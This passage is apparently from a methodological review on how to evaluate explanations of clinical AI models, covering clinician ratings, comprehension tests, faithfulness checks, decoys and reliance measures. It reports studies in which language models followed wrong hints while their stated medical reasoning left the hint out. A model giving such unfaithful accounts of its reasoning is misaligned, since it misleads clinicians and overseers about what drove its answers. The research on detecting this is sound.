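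Ten questions are too few to judge one clinician's calibration. A clinician who expects to get 75% right, and would in the long run, still has a 22% chance of getting six or fewer out of ten and looking overconfident by chance. The average over all the clinicians in a survey is more reliable, but it depends on how hard the questions are, because people tend to judge their own accuracy worst on difficult tasks, as Xuan and colleagues note. A developer could make clinicians look well calibrated by writing easy questions, so the percentage correct should always appear next to the calibration score.

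If rating every answer would take too long, the survey can include one question before the test: "How many of the next ten questions do you expect to get right?" A clinician who expects nine and gets six is overconfident by three questions.

### When ratings and test scores move together

Several recent experiments compare what people say they understand, or how they behave, with how well they do on a test. The participants in the experiments below were laypeople in both AI and medicine, so the results are only a rough guide to clinicians.

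Teaching can raise both people's understanding of a model and their rating of that understanding. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people with no expertise in AI. Each saw explanations of image classifiers produced by one of four methods, and had to use only these to choose the most accurate of three classifiers. A third of them then discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for the purpose. Averaged over the four methods, their accuracy rose from 46% to 67%, and their rating of their own understanding rose from 3.9 to 5.2 out of 7. Another third reread the material for 15 minutes, and neither measure changed much.

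The ratings were much less useful for comparing the methods. These are the averages for the 15 people who saw each method, before any teaching:

| Explanation method | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.3 | 36% |
| Grad-CAM (a saliency map) | 4.0 | 79% |
| SHAP | 3.9 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients (another saliency method) | 3.7 | 21% |

LIME got the highest rating, though people who used it did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Each person saw only one method, so they had nothing to compare it with. The test wasn't ideal either, because people could do well by choosing the explanation that looked most sensible. The researchers had picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations.

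In the restaurant study, ratings and scores agreed somewhat better. The system used one of three rules to combine the friends' preferences. Participants scored significantly lower with approval voting, which counts how many friends rated a restaurant above 3, than with a second rule, and they rated their understanding of it significantly lower than their understanding of the third. Explaining the rule with text or a graph made no significant difference to scores or ratings.

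People may also rely on a model more without being any better at predicting it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Those who received counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature later left the estimate to the AI more often than those who received no explanation. But no type of explanation made a significant difference to how well participants predicted the AI's output for new houses.

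The researchers also treat the accuracy of participants' price estimates as a sign that they understood the model, and the ranges did improve that accuracy. But participants could see the AI's prediction while estimating, so they could have improved by copying it. A clinical team should hide the model's output during a comprehension test for the same reason.

More complex explanations can also increase errors without lowering people's ratings of their own understanding. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed 49 lay people written explanations of decision trees for heart disease. Participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, then picked out the features that mattered in the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.71 for a simple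 explanation of one patient's prediction and 0.74 for a complex explanation of a whole tree, while the error rate rose from 7% to 30%. Some of that increase is because a whole tree has more features to pick out, but errors also rose significantly between the simpler and the more complex whole trees.

Wording contributed to those errors. Some explanations said a patient was high-risk "even if" a feature was normal, and about half of the readers or more left that feature out. Teams that use language models to write explanations for clinicians should check for this phrase.

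These experiments suggest that ratings change when people learn something new or struggle to read a chart, and change much less with complexity that people don't notice. Ratings are therefore a reasonable way to find charts that nobody can read, but a team choosing between two readable models should use clinicians' test scores.

### Whether the questions are the right ones

A clinician who does badly on a comprehension test can fairly object that it covered the wrong things. The computer calculates the risk, so a doctor on a ward may never need to predict it. But the doctor may need to know which patients the model was never meant for, and a test about the shape of a curve doesn't cover that.

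Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that their statements covered interpretability only to a limited extent. To keep the evaluation simple, they removed the confidence intervals and the histograms showing how many patients each part of a curve was based on. One doctor complained about not knowing the number of patients. A spike based on 12 patients deserves much less trust than one based on 1,200, and questions about reading the curve can't test whether a doctor has considered this.

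The doctors also judged each function separately. The model had one curve for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and others for the separate parts of that score. A doctor could understand each curve and still misjudge the model's prediction for an unconscious patient, because the model adds the curves' effects together. None of the questions resembled the most important one in the pneumonia project, which was why asthmatic patients had survived.

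This objection applies at least as strongly to ratings. A clinician who reports understanding a model has also decided what there is to understand, but nobody else can see what they decided. Others can read and criticize the questions in a test, so a team can improve them.

The team should start with mistakes that could hurt a patient. It can ask clinicians from the target specialty how someone might misuse the model, then write a question to catch each mistake. Before the survey, it should try the questions on a few people who know the model well and a few clinicians who have never seen it. If those who know the model disagree about an answer, the question is ambiguous. If those who have never seen it do much better than chance, the question tests their medical knowledge, and the team should replace it.

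## Checking whether the explanation describes the model

A clinician can read an explanation correctly, answer every question about it, and still be wrong about the model. For example, a careful reader can understand a SHAP chart that shows lactate raising a patient's predicted risk, but the chart doesn't show whether the model really used lactate that way. An understandability rating measures how easy the chart is to understand, not whether it describes the model accurately.

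*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* is an extreme case because its simulation had no model. The researchers made up the AI advice given to intensive care doctors on doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. They also invented four types of explanation, including a list of the five features that mattered most. A doctor could have understood all four perfectly without learning anything about a model.

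### Faithful, plausible and clinically correct

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg, who drew this distinction, argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement, according to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). An explanation is clinically correct if it agrees with medical knowledge. It can have any two of these properties without the third.

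The pneumonia model's asthma rule was faithful because it was part of the model, but it was clinically wrong about who needed a hospital bed. An explanation that rules out sepsis because the patient's temperature is normal might convince a tired junior doctor, but septic patients can have normal temperatures.

The most worrying case for a survey is an explanation that is plausible and clinically correct but unfaithful. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), radiologists rated saliency maps for a model that detects collapsed lungs. Some of the maps were artificial, drawn from the true outline of the collapse without using the model. When the model had correctly found a collapsed lung, radiologists rated 19 of 30 artificial maps useful (63%), compared with 47 of 90 (52%) and 46 of 90 (51%) for two real methods. With so few maps, the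 gap could easily be due to chance, but the radiologists showed no sign of preferring maps that came from the model.

### Reasons written by a different model

Hou and Wang surveyed 32 American clinicians, of whom 78% were nurses and 9% were doctors. The clinicians rated four kinds of explanation for a neural network that predicts from a patient's admission note whether the patient will die in hospital. The network classified about 88% of test patients correctly. Since only about 10% of those patients died, predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 90% of the time. That rule would be useless because it would miss every death, whereas the network identified some of the patients who died. Still, a network with this record may well rely on some poor clues, which a faithful explanation should expose.

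The four kinds of explanation had very different access to the network:

| Explanation | What it took from the network | Clinicians' response |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for and against the prediction | The predicted outcome | Most understandable and most reasonable, with no negative ratings; first choice of 15 |
| LIME word highlights | Its predictions for altered copies of the note | Mixed; first choice of 12 |
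| Three similar past patients | The predicted outcome (a separately trained network judged similarity) | Mixed, but more understandable than LIME |
| Attention highlights | Its internal weights for each word | Least understandable and least reasonable; first choice of nobody |

GPT-4 wrote the reasons. It received the admission note, the predicted outcome and six example notes, and had to give the top three reasons for and against that outcome. Its reasons made a good clinician's case for the prediction, but it had no information about how the network made that prediction. The network could have predicted death because the note contained the word "intubated", or because of a quirk in how the hospital formats its notes. GPT-4 would have received the same note and outcome in both cases, so its reasons could not have reflected the difference.

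Fifteen clinicians praised the written reasons as accurate. In Hou and Wang's coding of the comments, "accurate" meant that an explanation matched clinicians' expectations and thought processes, which is plausibility. Eighteen agreed that the reasons increased their confidence. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little relevance to the outcome, and several were bothered by highlighted words such as "of" and "with". It is useful to know if the network gives weight to "of", but a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word changed the prediction. Nobody measured the faithfulness of any of the four explanations, so we can't assume that the least popular one was the most faithful.

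Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand for obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This is reasonable in a comparison of formats, since one absurd example could lead clinicians to rate a good format poorly. But it also removes the cases in which clinicians would have seen an explanation method fail. The survey is decent evidence that clinicians, and nurses in particular, like short written reasons, but not that these reasons help them understand the network.

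A later experiment asked people directly whether an explanation had helped them see how an AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw the reasoning R1 had written before answering. Another group saw an argument for R1's answer, written afterwards by a different model. Participants found the other model's argument helpful in 83% of responses and R1's own reasoning helpful in only 56.5%.

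R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, as Palod and colleagues point out, and raw reasoning is harder to read than a tidy argument. Still, participants rated the text with no connection to R1's working as the better explanation of it. Their ratings also seem to have depended on whether they believed the answer. Participants who found R1's reasoning helpful judged 87% of its answers correct, compared with 36% among those who did not.

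### Testing the reasons a language model gives

A team can test a language model's explanation of its own answer by changing the question. If a blood result is the stated reason, removing it should affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues ran three such tests on three commercial models from 2025, using 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

In the first test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. In the second, they showed the model three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, to see whether it would start favouring B. It hardly ever did, so there was no hidden influence for the explanations to leave out. In the third, they added a hint naming the correct answer or a wrong one. These are the results of the first test and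 of the wrong hints:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one quotation removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The strongest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from the models' responses to wrong hints. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26% when the hint was wrong, so the hint was influencing its answers, but its explanations gave medical reasons and left the hint out. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but was just as likely to follow the hint when it mentioned it as when it didn't. A keyword search counted the mentions, so it could have missed subtle ones. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia" into a chatbot might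 get a fluent medical argument for pneumonia when the chatbot's answer is based on that remark.

The removal test is harder to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing a step helped more often than it harmed, because removal corrected 14% to 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% to 11% of right ones. But there were far more right answers to spoil. For ChatGPT, 5% of 92 right answers is about 4.6, while 31% of 8 wrong answers is about 2.5. On balance removal did harm, which is why accuracy fell by two points. (The same arithmetic supports the eight-point fall for Claude in the paper's appendix over the one-point fall in its main text.)

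An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a step played no part in the model's reasoning, either. In the paper's example, a baby has recurrent infections, silver hair and a distinctive blood smear. Blanking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the hair, the smear and a later mention of his infections, so a good paediatrician would still make the same diagnosis.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned a similar test into a score. If a model answers question $q$ with $A(q)$ and cites a set of concepts $C$, its causal faithfulness score is the share of those concepts whose removal changes the answer:

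$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\left|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}\right|}{|C|}$$

The average score across six language models and 150 exam questions was 0.233. It was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

We doubt this interpretation, because guessing also raises the score. A model that picked one of the five options at random would change its answer after 80% of removals and score 0.8 without using any of the concepts. Models did score higher on questions they answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. In the paper's worked example of a newborn with a heart defect, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as changing the answer, although the case as printed doesn't mention the syndrome. Anyone who uses such a score should also repeat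 the unaltered question and subtract how often the answer changes anyway.

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three models' replies to 30 posts from a medical forum. The abstract refers to physicians' assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, none of which is faithfulness. They gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Lay people's ratings of trustworthiness were much closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

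The forum posts were separate from the exam questions, so the study can't show whether people rate more faithful explanations higher. It only allows a comparison of three models. ChatGPT had the best ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness and never mentioned the wrong hints, while Claude mentioned half of them with no obvious benefit to its ratings. To find out whether faithfulness affects ratings, a team would have to collect ratings and run the tests on the same explanations.

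### A misleading explanation that matches the model

Developers often support a post-hoc explanation by reporting its fidelity, the share of cases in which a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the original. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have very high fidelity and still hide what people most want to know.

They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a set of if-then rules that did the opposite, along with three explanations of it. Forty-one students each saw either the rules themselves or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

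| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are very large, and the students' written reasons also show that race and gender drove their decisions. The study measured trust rather than understanding, and the students weren't clinicians. But we see no reason why medical training would help people detect the misleading explanation, because it was simple to read and matched the model's output for more than 98% of defendants.

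An explanation can have high fidelity without using the same features as the model, because features can be correlated. Suppose a hospital model uses enrolment in Medicare, the American insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An explanation that uses age instead would match the model's predictions for nearly every patient. To find out which feature the model uses, the team has to change one while holding the other fixed, for example by running the model on a 70-year-old's record with and without Medicare. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students query the model interactively, including about how it treated different races, and only one trusted it.

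### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same model prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered this problem in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that data scientists then have little evidence about which explanation to trust.

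Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of deterioration if a patient has high lactate, low blood pressure or both, and 10% otherwise. This patient has both. If a method resets one feature at a time to normal, the risk stays at 60%, so each feature gets an importance of zero. SHAP, measured against a patient with neither problem, averages over the order in which the features are added. Whichever feature is added first raises the risk by 50 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 25. The results differ because the methods define importance differently, which a clinician who sees only one chart has no way of knowing.

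*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) showed such disagreements to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors did. For another, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

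The clinicians were not very concerned about the disagreement, as long as the alert itself was accurate. A senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take any alert seriously and examine the patient, even if the explanation was "not that great". But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

This attitude is sensible for an alert meant mainly to bring someone to the bedside, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to install, where the reasons matter as much as the alerts. The interviews also used only correct alerts, and on a ward nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct. When clinicians did prefer one method, they tended to judge by plausibility. One neonatal doctor chose the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". The researchers' own standard, the vital sign that triggered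 the alarm, is similarly limited. It shows what went wrong with the patient, but the model may have predicted the alarm from something else.

### Decoys and faithfulness scores

A survey can include decoys, which are explanations that look real but don't describe the model's prediction for the patient on the screen. Some earlier studies used empty explanations in this way. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with either informative explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", or empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Learners rated the explanatory power of both kinds similarly, but those who had seen the informative ones did significantly better on later puzzles. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a similar control with electricity forecasts.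 Written explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, and the rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were language models, though, so clinicians might respond differently. Raters have done better in other experiments, including one reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues in which meaningful and meaningless explanations produced significantly different confidence. A team therefore can't assume in advance whether its clinicians will recognize decoys.

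Three kinds of decoy suit a clinical survey, and equal ratings mean something different for each:

| Decoy | What it means if clinicians rate it as highly as the real explanation |
|---|---|
| The explanation of another patient's prediction | They are not checking the explanation against the patient |
| The same method applied to a copy of the model with random weights | Their ratings don't depend on anything the model learned |
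| Reasons written by someone who knows only the patient and the prediction | Their ratings reward good medical reasoning, whether or not the model used it |

The decoy explanation should come from a similar patient with a similar predicted risk. If it mentions a lactate result that this patient never had, anyone paying attention will reject it.

The random-weights decoy comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A model's weights hold everything it has learned, so scrambling them should change any explanation that depends on what it learned. A team can check this by computer before involving clinicians. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) ran this check on a medical imaging model with an AUC of 0.98. Maps from the GradCAM method degraded badly as the weights were scrambled, but maps from several other methods barely changed.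 If a method's maps look alike with real and random weights, the team should drop the method rather than spend clinicians' time on it. A method that fails once may still be usable elsewhere, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and data.

The third decoy is the hardest to spot and the most informative. Hou and Wang's written reasons were effectively this decoy, and they won.

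Suppose clinicians give real explanations an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, and give decoys, which explain something else, 5.5. These ratings would be no evidence for or against the faithfulness of the real explanations, since a true account and a false one can be equally clear. Yet a paper that reported only the 5.6 could present it as strong support for the model's interpretability. If the decoys score much lower, clinicians are at least responding to the content. But they may have rejected the decoys for being medically odd, so the real explanations still need a separate test of faithfulness.

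Clinicians should learn about the decoys once the survey is over, as the doctors in the intensive care simulation did.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, recommends evaluating plausibility and fidelity separately. The simplest way to do this in a survey is to print a faithfulness score beside each explanation's average rating. For highlighted text, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) describes two common measures. Sufficiency is how well the highlighted words alone reproduce the prediction, and comprehensiveness is how fully they include everything relevant to it. Suppose a model gives a 0.80 probability of sepsis from the full note, 0.75 from the highlighted words alone, and 0.30 from the note without them. The highlighted words nearly reproduce the prediction and the rest of the note doesn't, so the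 highlights look faithful. If the probability without them were 0.78, the model could evidently make nearly the same prediction without those words, however sensible they looked to a clinician.

These measures need a control too, because deleting words produces strange text, which may itself change the model's prediction. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words shows how much of the change comes from the strangeness of the text. Written explanations need a different method. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* splits the text into single claims to check separately. For "high lactate raised the risk more than low blood pressure did", the team would check whether each factor raised the model's predicted risk and whether lactate raised it more.

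Plausibility and faithfulness scores can differ sharply. *LExT* (2025) scored language models on medical questions and found that explanations from BioMistral, a medical model, were highly plausible but did badly on faithfulness. A survey that measured only plausibility would have made BioMistral look like a good choice.

### What a transparent model solves

With a transparent model such as the clock-drawing score, clinicians read the rule itself, so there is no separate explanation method that could misrepresent it. Most of the checks above are therefore unnecessary.

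An interpretable model serves as its own explanation only when clinicians see the whole model. Caruana's team listed six terms for each readmission prediction, and a summary like this can leave out something important. If a language model turns those six terms into a paragraph, that paragraph needs to be checked against the model, as any other written explanation would.

Overlapping features are a deeper problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani's most misleading explanation was a short set of readable rules. If a court had used those rules as its model, they would have been transparent and free of race and gender, but they would still have produced the same decision as the untrustworthy model for 98.2% of defendants. Similarly, a hospital point score that leaves out a patient's income can recover much of it from postcode and insurance. A clinician can understand every line of such a score without noticing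 that some lines stand in for income. To detect such substitutes, the team has to compare the score's predictions and errors across groups of patients, including groups defined by features that the score leaves out.

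## Comparing ratings with clinical decisions

Clinicians can understand a faithful explanation and still make no better decisions. They may have already known everything in it, or they may find it so convincing that they stop checking the model's advice. To claim that explanations help clinicians, a team therefore has to observe clinicians making decisions and compare those decisions with the ratings.

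### Three decisions on each case

The most direct method is to have clinicians decide each case three times: without advice, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction and its explanation. The change from the first decision to the second is due to the prediction, and the change from the second to the third is due to the explanation. Some of the predictions have to be wrong, because a clinician who accepts every prediction looks excellent as long as the model is right. Recording the first decision matters just as much. In Pavia, half of the predictions were wrong and clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions, but nobody had recorded what they would have decided alone, so we can't tell how many of their errors the model caused.

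When clinicians decide a case before and after seeing advice, the second look can improve their decision even if the advice doesn't. The team should therefore include some cases where clinicians decide again without advice. People may also be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it, so the experiment could underestimate the influence of the advice if the hospital's software will show the advice immediately.

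Another option is to have each clinician decide once per patient, and to vary which clinicians get advice or an explanation for that patient. This avoids both problems, but it shows only how advice affects the average decision, not whether a particular clinician changed their mind.

### Counting reliance

Reliance is how far a clinician's decision follows the model's advice. It can be observed only when the clinician's first answer differs from the model's, since a clinician who already agreed had nothing to change. Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is correct. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice.

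In 100 hypothetical cases where clinicians initially disagreed with the model, its advice was right in 60 and wrong in 40.

| What the clinician did | Type of reliance | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | Appropriate | 42 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rejected right advice | Under-reliance | 18 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Switched to wrong advice | Over-reliance | 14 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
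| Rejected wrong advice | Appropriate | 26 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Clinicians followed the advice in 70 cases with the explanation and 56 without it, but appropriate reliance fell slightly, from 68% to 66%. The explanation therefore made the advice more persuasive but did not help clinicians judge it.

Like an average rating, the overall percentage depends on how many wrong predictions the team included. If clinicians behaved the same way but the advice was right in 90% of these disagreements, appropriate reliance would rise from 69.5% to 76.5% with the explanation. A paper should therefore again report results for right and wrong advice separately.

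For decisions about numbers, such as doses, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{y_1 - y_2}{y_1 - y_m}$$

Here $y_1$ is the clinician's first estimate, $y_2$ is their estimate after the advice, and $y_m$ is the model's estimate. Suppose a sonographer estimates that a fetus is 30 weeks old, the model's estimate is 26, and the sonographer then changes their own estimate to 27. The weight of advice is 3/4, because the sonographer moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate.

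The weight of advice doesn't show whether the clinician was right to move towards the model's estimate. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, propose comparing the model's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate. Moving towards the model counts as appropriate if the model was closer to the truth, and as over-reliance if it wasn't. In the example, the sonographer's move was appropriate if the fetus was 25 weeks old, but was over-reliance if it was 31 weeks old.

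This definition needs no arbitrary rule about how close an estimate must be to count as correct, but it can classify good judgement as over-reliance. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 27 and the truth is 23. The model's error is larger, so a sonographer who moves to 23 counts as over-relying on the model. Teams should also report the error of the final estimate.

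### Eighty-six doctors and sixteen patients

The best-known evidence against ratings comes from *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), a study of 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor saw 16 simulated patients with sepsis, the first four for practice. For every patient, they chose the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

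Every doctor took part in all four arms of the experiment, with different patients in each. In the baseline arm, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the doses recommended by a model called the AI Clinician, or those recommendations with an explanation. The explanation listed the five patient features that had most influenced the model's recommendation.

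The researchers compared the doses for each patient with those that other doctors chose for the same patient in the baseline arm:

| What doctors saw | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

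(These shifts ignore direction, so ordinary differences between doctors would produce a shift even if the information had no effect. This may be why 70 ml was not significant.)

The recommendations clearly changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. Doctors' doses became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than what they chose unaided, but varied more when it was higher.

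After the last patient, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The mean was 2.22 for doctors in training and 1.97 for senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on using self-reports to assess explanations with clinical experts.

### What the missing correlation can show

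This conclusion is too broad because the doctors rated how useful the explanation was, not how well they understood it. They could have understood the five features perfectly and still had no use for them. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so it showed why the patient belonged to the group but not why the group should get that dose. A doctor who understood this limitation would have had good reason to give the explanation a 1 for usefulness.

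The timing of the question also made a correlation hard to find. Each doctor gave a single rating at the end for all the explanations together. The paper's p-values for a related analysis imply that each doctor wrote six prescriptions with AI advice, so probably only three came with an explanation. Three prescriptions give a very noisy measure of how likely a doctor is to follow advice.

Noise reduces the observed correlation between two measures to the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the rating had a reliability of 0.6 and adherence had one of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. A study with 86 doctors would detect a correlation of that size slightly less than half the time. We made up these reliabilities, but they aren't pessimistic for a rating based on a single question and adherence measured over three prescriptions.

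The biggest problem is that adherence to the advice doesn't measure how good a decision was. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the researchers couldn't tell when following the AI Clinician was a mistake. An explanation can be useful because it persuades a doctor to accept good advice or because it exposes bad advice, and some doctors did comment that the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. If one doctor found the explanations useful for accepting advice and another for rejecting it, both would rate them highly, but one would follow the advice more and the other less.

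The ratings are also more informative when averaged. The doctors as a group found the explanations of little use, and the explanations had little effect on the group's doses. From the ratings alone, a developer would have correctly guessed that this explanation wasn't worth adding. The experiment is good evidence that a usefulness rating can't identify which doctors will follow a model, but much weaker evidence against using ratings to reject a poor explanation.

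### Eighty chest X-rays with imperfect advice

A better test would ask for a rating after every case and use cases with known answers. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) did both in *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system gave advice about one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged the finding not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was correct 70% of the time.

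Each participant read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and described them as four different AI models, although the same classifier produced all the advice. Participants in the top 20% for accuracy earned double pay, which gave everyone a reason to stay careful.

Three radiologists judged whether the advice was correct and rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can describe the X-ray correctly and still accompany a wrong diagnosis. The study did not measure faithfulness, which is separate from clinical correctness.

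Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong:

- When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map alone.
- When wrong advice came with text that was mostly correct about the X-ray, participants were about 10 points more likely to accept the advice than with no explanation.
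- When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with a map, because they accepted the advice anyway.

Text therefore made people more likely to agree with the AI system, which helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong. Text would have looked like an improvement in an experiment that used only correct advice.

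Combining text with a map worked best when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In those cases, participants given both were 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those given text alone. A hospital can't count on these gains, because clinicians don't know in advance whether the quality of an explanation matches the quality of the advice. When the two didn't match, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by about 4 points, though the effect was only borderline significant.

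### Ratings of the X-ray explanations

At the end, participants ranked the four "models". The one with text alone had the best average rank, 1.85, compared with 2.05 for text and a map, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for a map alone. It also got the highest ratings on all five characteristics in the survey. Participants believed that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

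A developer who based the choice of format on these ratings would have chosen text alone, the format with which participants made the most mistakes when the advice was wrong. The ratings couldn't have reflected these mistakes, because people who accept wrong advice don't know that it is wrong.

The ratings of individual cases were more informative. After each X-ray, participants rated how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the AI system was right. Text again scored highest, but participants also gave higher ratings when their own decision was correct. Kayser and colleagues describe perceived and actual usefulness as "somewhat aligned", and they found no significant difference in alignment between the types of explanation.

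We suspect that ratings align with correct decisions partly because participants also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the advice. If the advice is right 70% of the time, agreeing with it is usually correct. Suppose clinicians accept 75% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, and always rate an explanation 5 when they agree and 3 when they don't. Their ratings would average 4.5 for correct decisions and 3.9 for incorrect ones, even if they could not tell which explanations had helped them.

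One result is harder to explain this way. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated a saliency map as more useful if the radiologists had judged it less correct. A map that highlights the wrong part of the lung is a good clue that something has gone wrong, and some participants seem to have noticed this and rated the map as more useful because of it. Ratings of text explanations did not show this pattern.

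A team can check for the agreement problem by comparing ratings only among cases where the clinician disagreed with the model. If clinicians gave higher ratings to explanations that helped them reject wrong advice than to explanations they ignored when rejecting correct advice, the ratings contain some information about decisions.

### Ten clinicians who reacted differently

Averages can hide large differences between clinicians. In the study of fetal age, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated age from ultrasound images of the head in three stages, at least a day apart. They had no help in the first stage, the model's estimate in the second, and both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation showed heat maps and parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one.

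The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The second improvement was not significant, and some of it could have come from practice. Rates of appropriate reliance were also similar without explanations (65.8%) and with them (69.2%). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had always copied its estimates. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

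Individual clinicians' results varied much more. With explanations, two clinicians' errors fell by 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6. The share of images for which a clinician's estimate fell within the model's range rose from 49% to 98% for one clinician and dropped from 97% to 69% for another. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

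Clinicians who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them tended to have larger reductions in error (r = −0.74). This is the opposite of the result in intensive care, but the correlation is based on only ten people. We calculate a 95% confidence interval of −0.93 to −0.21, so the correlation could be weak or very strong.

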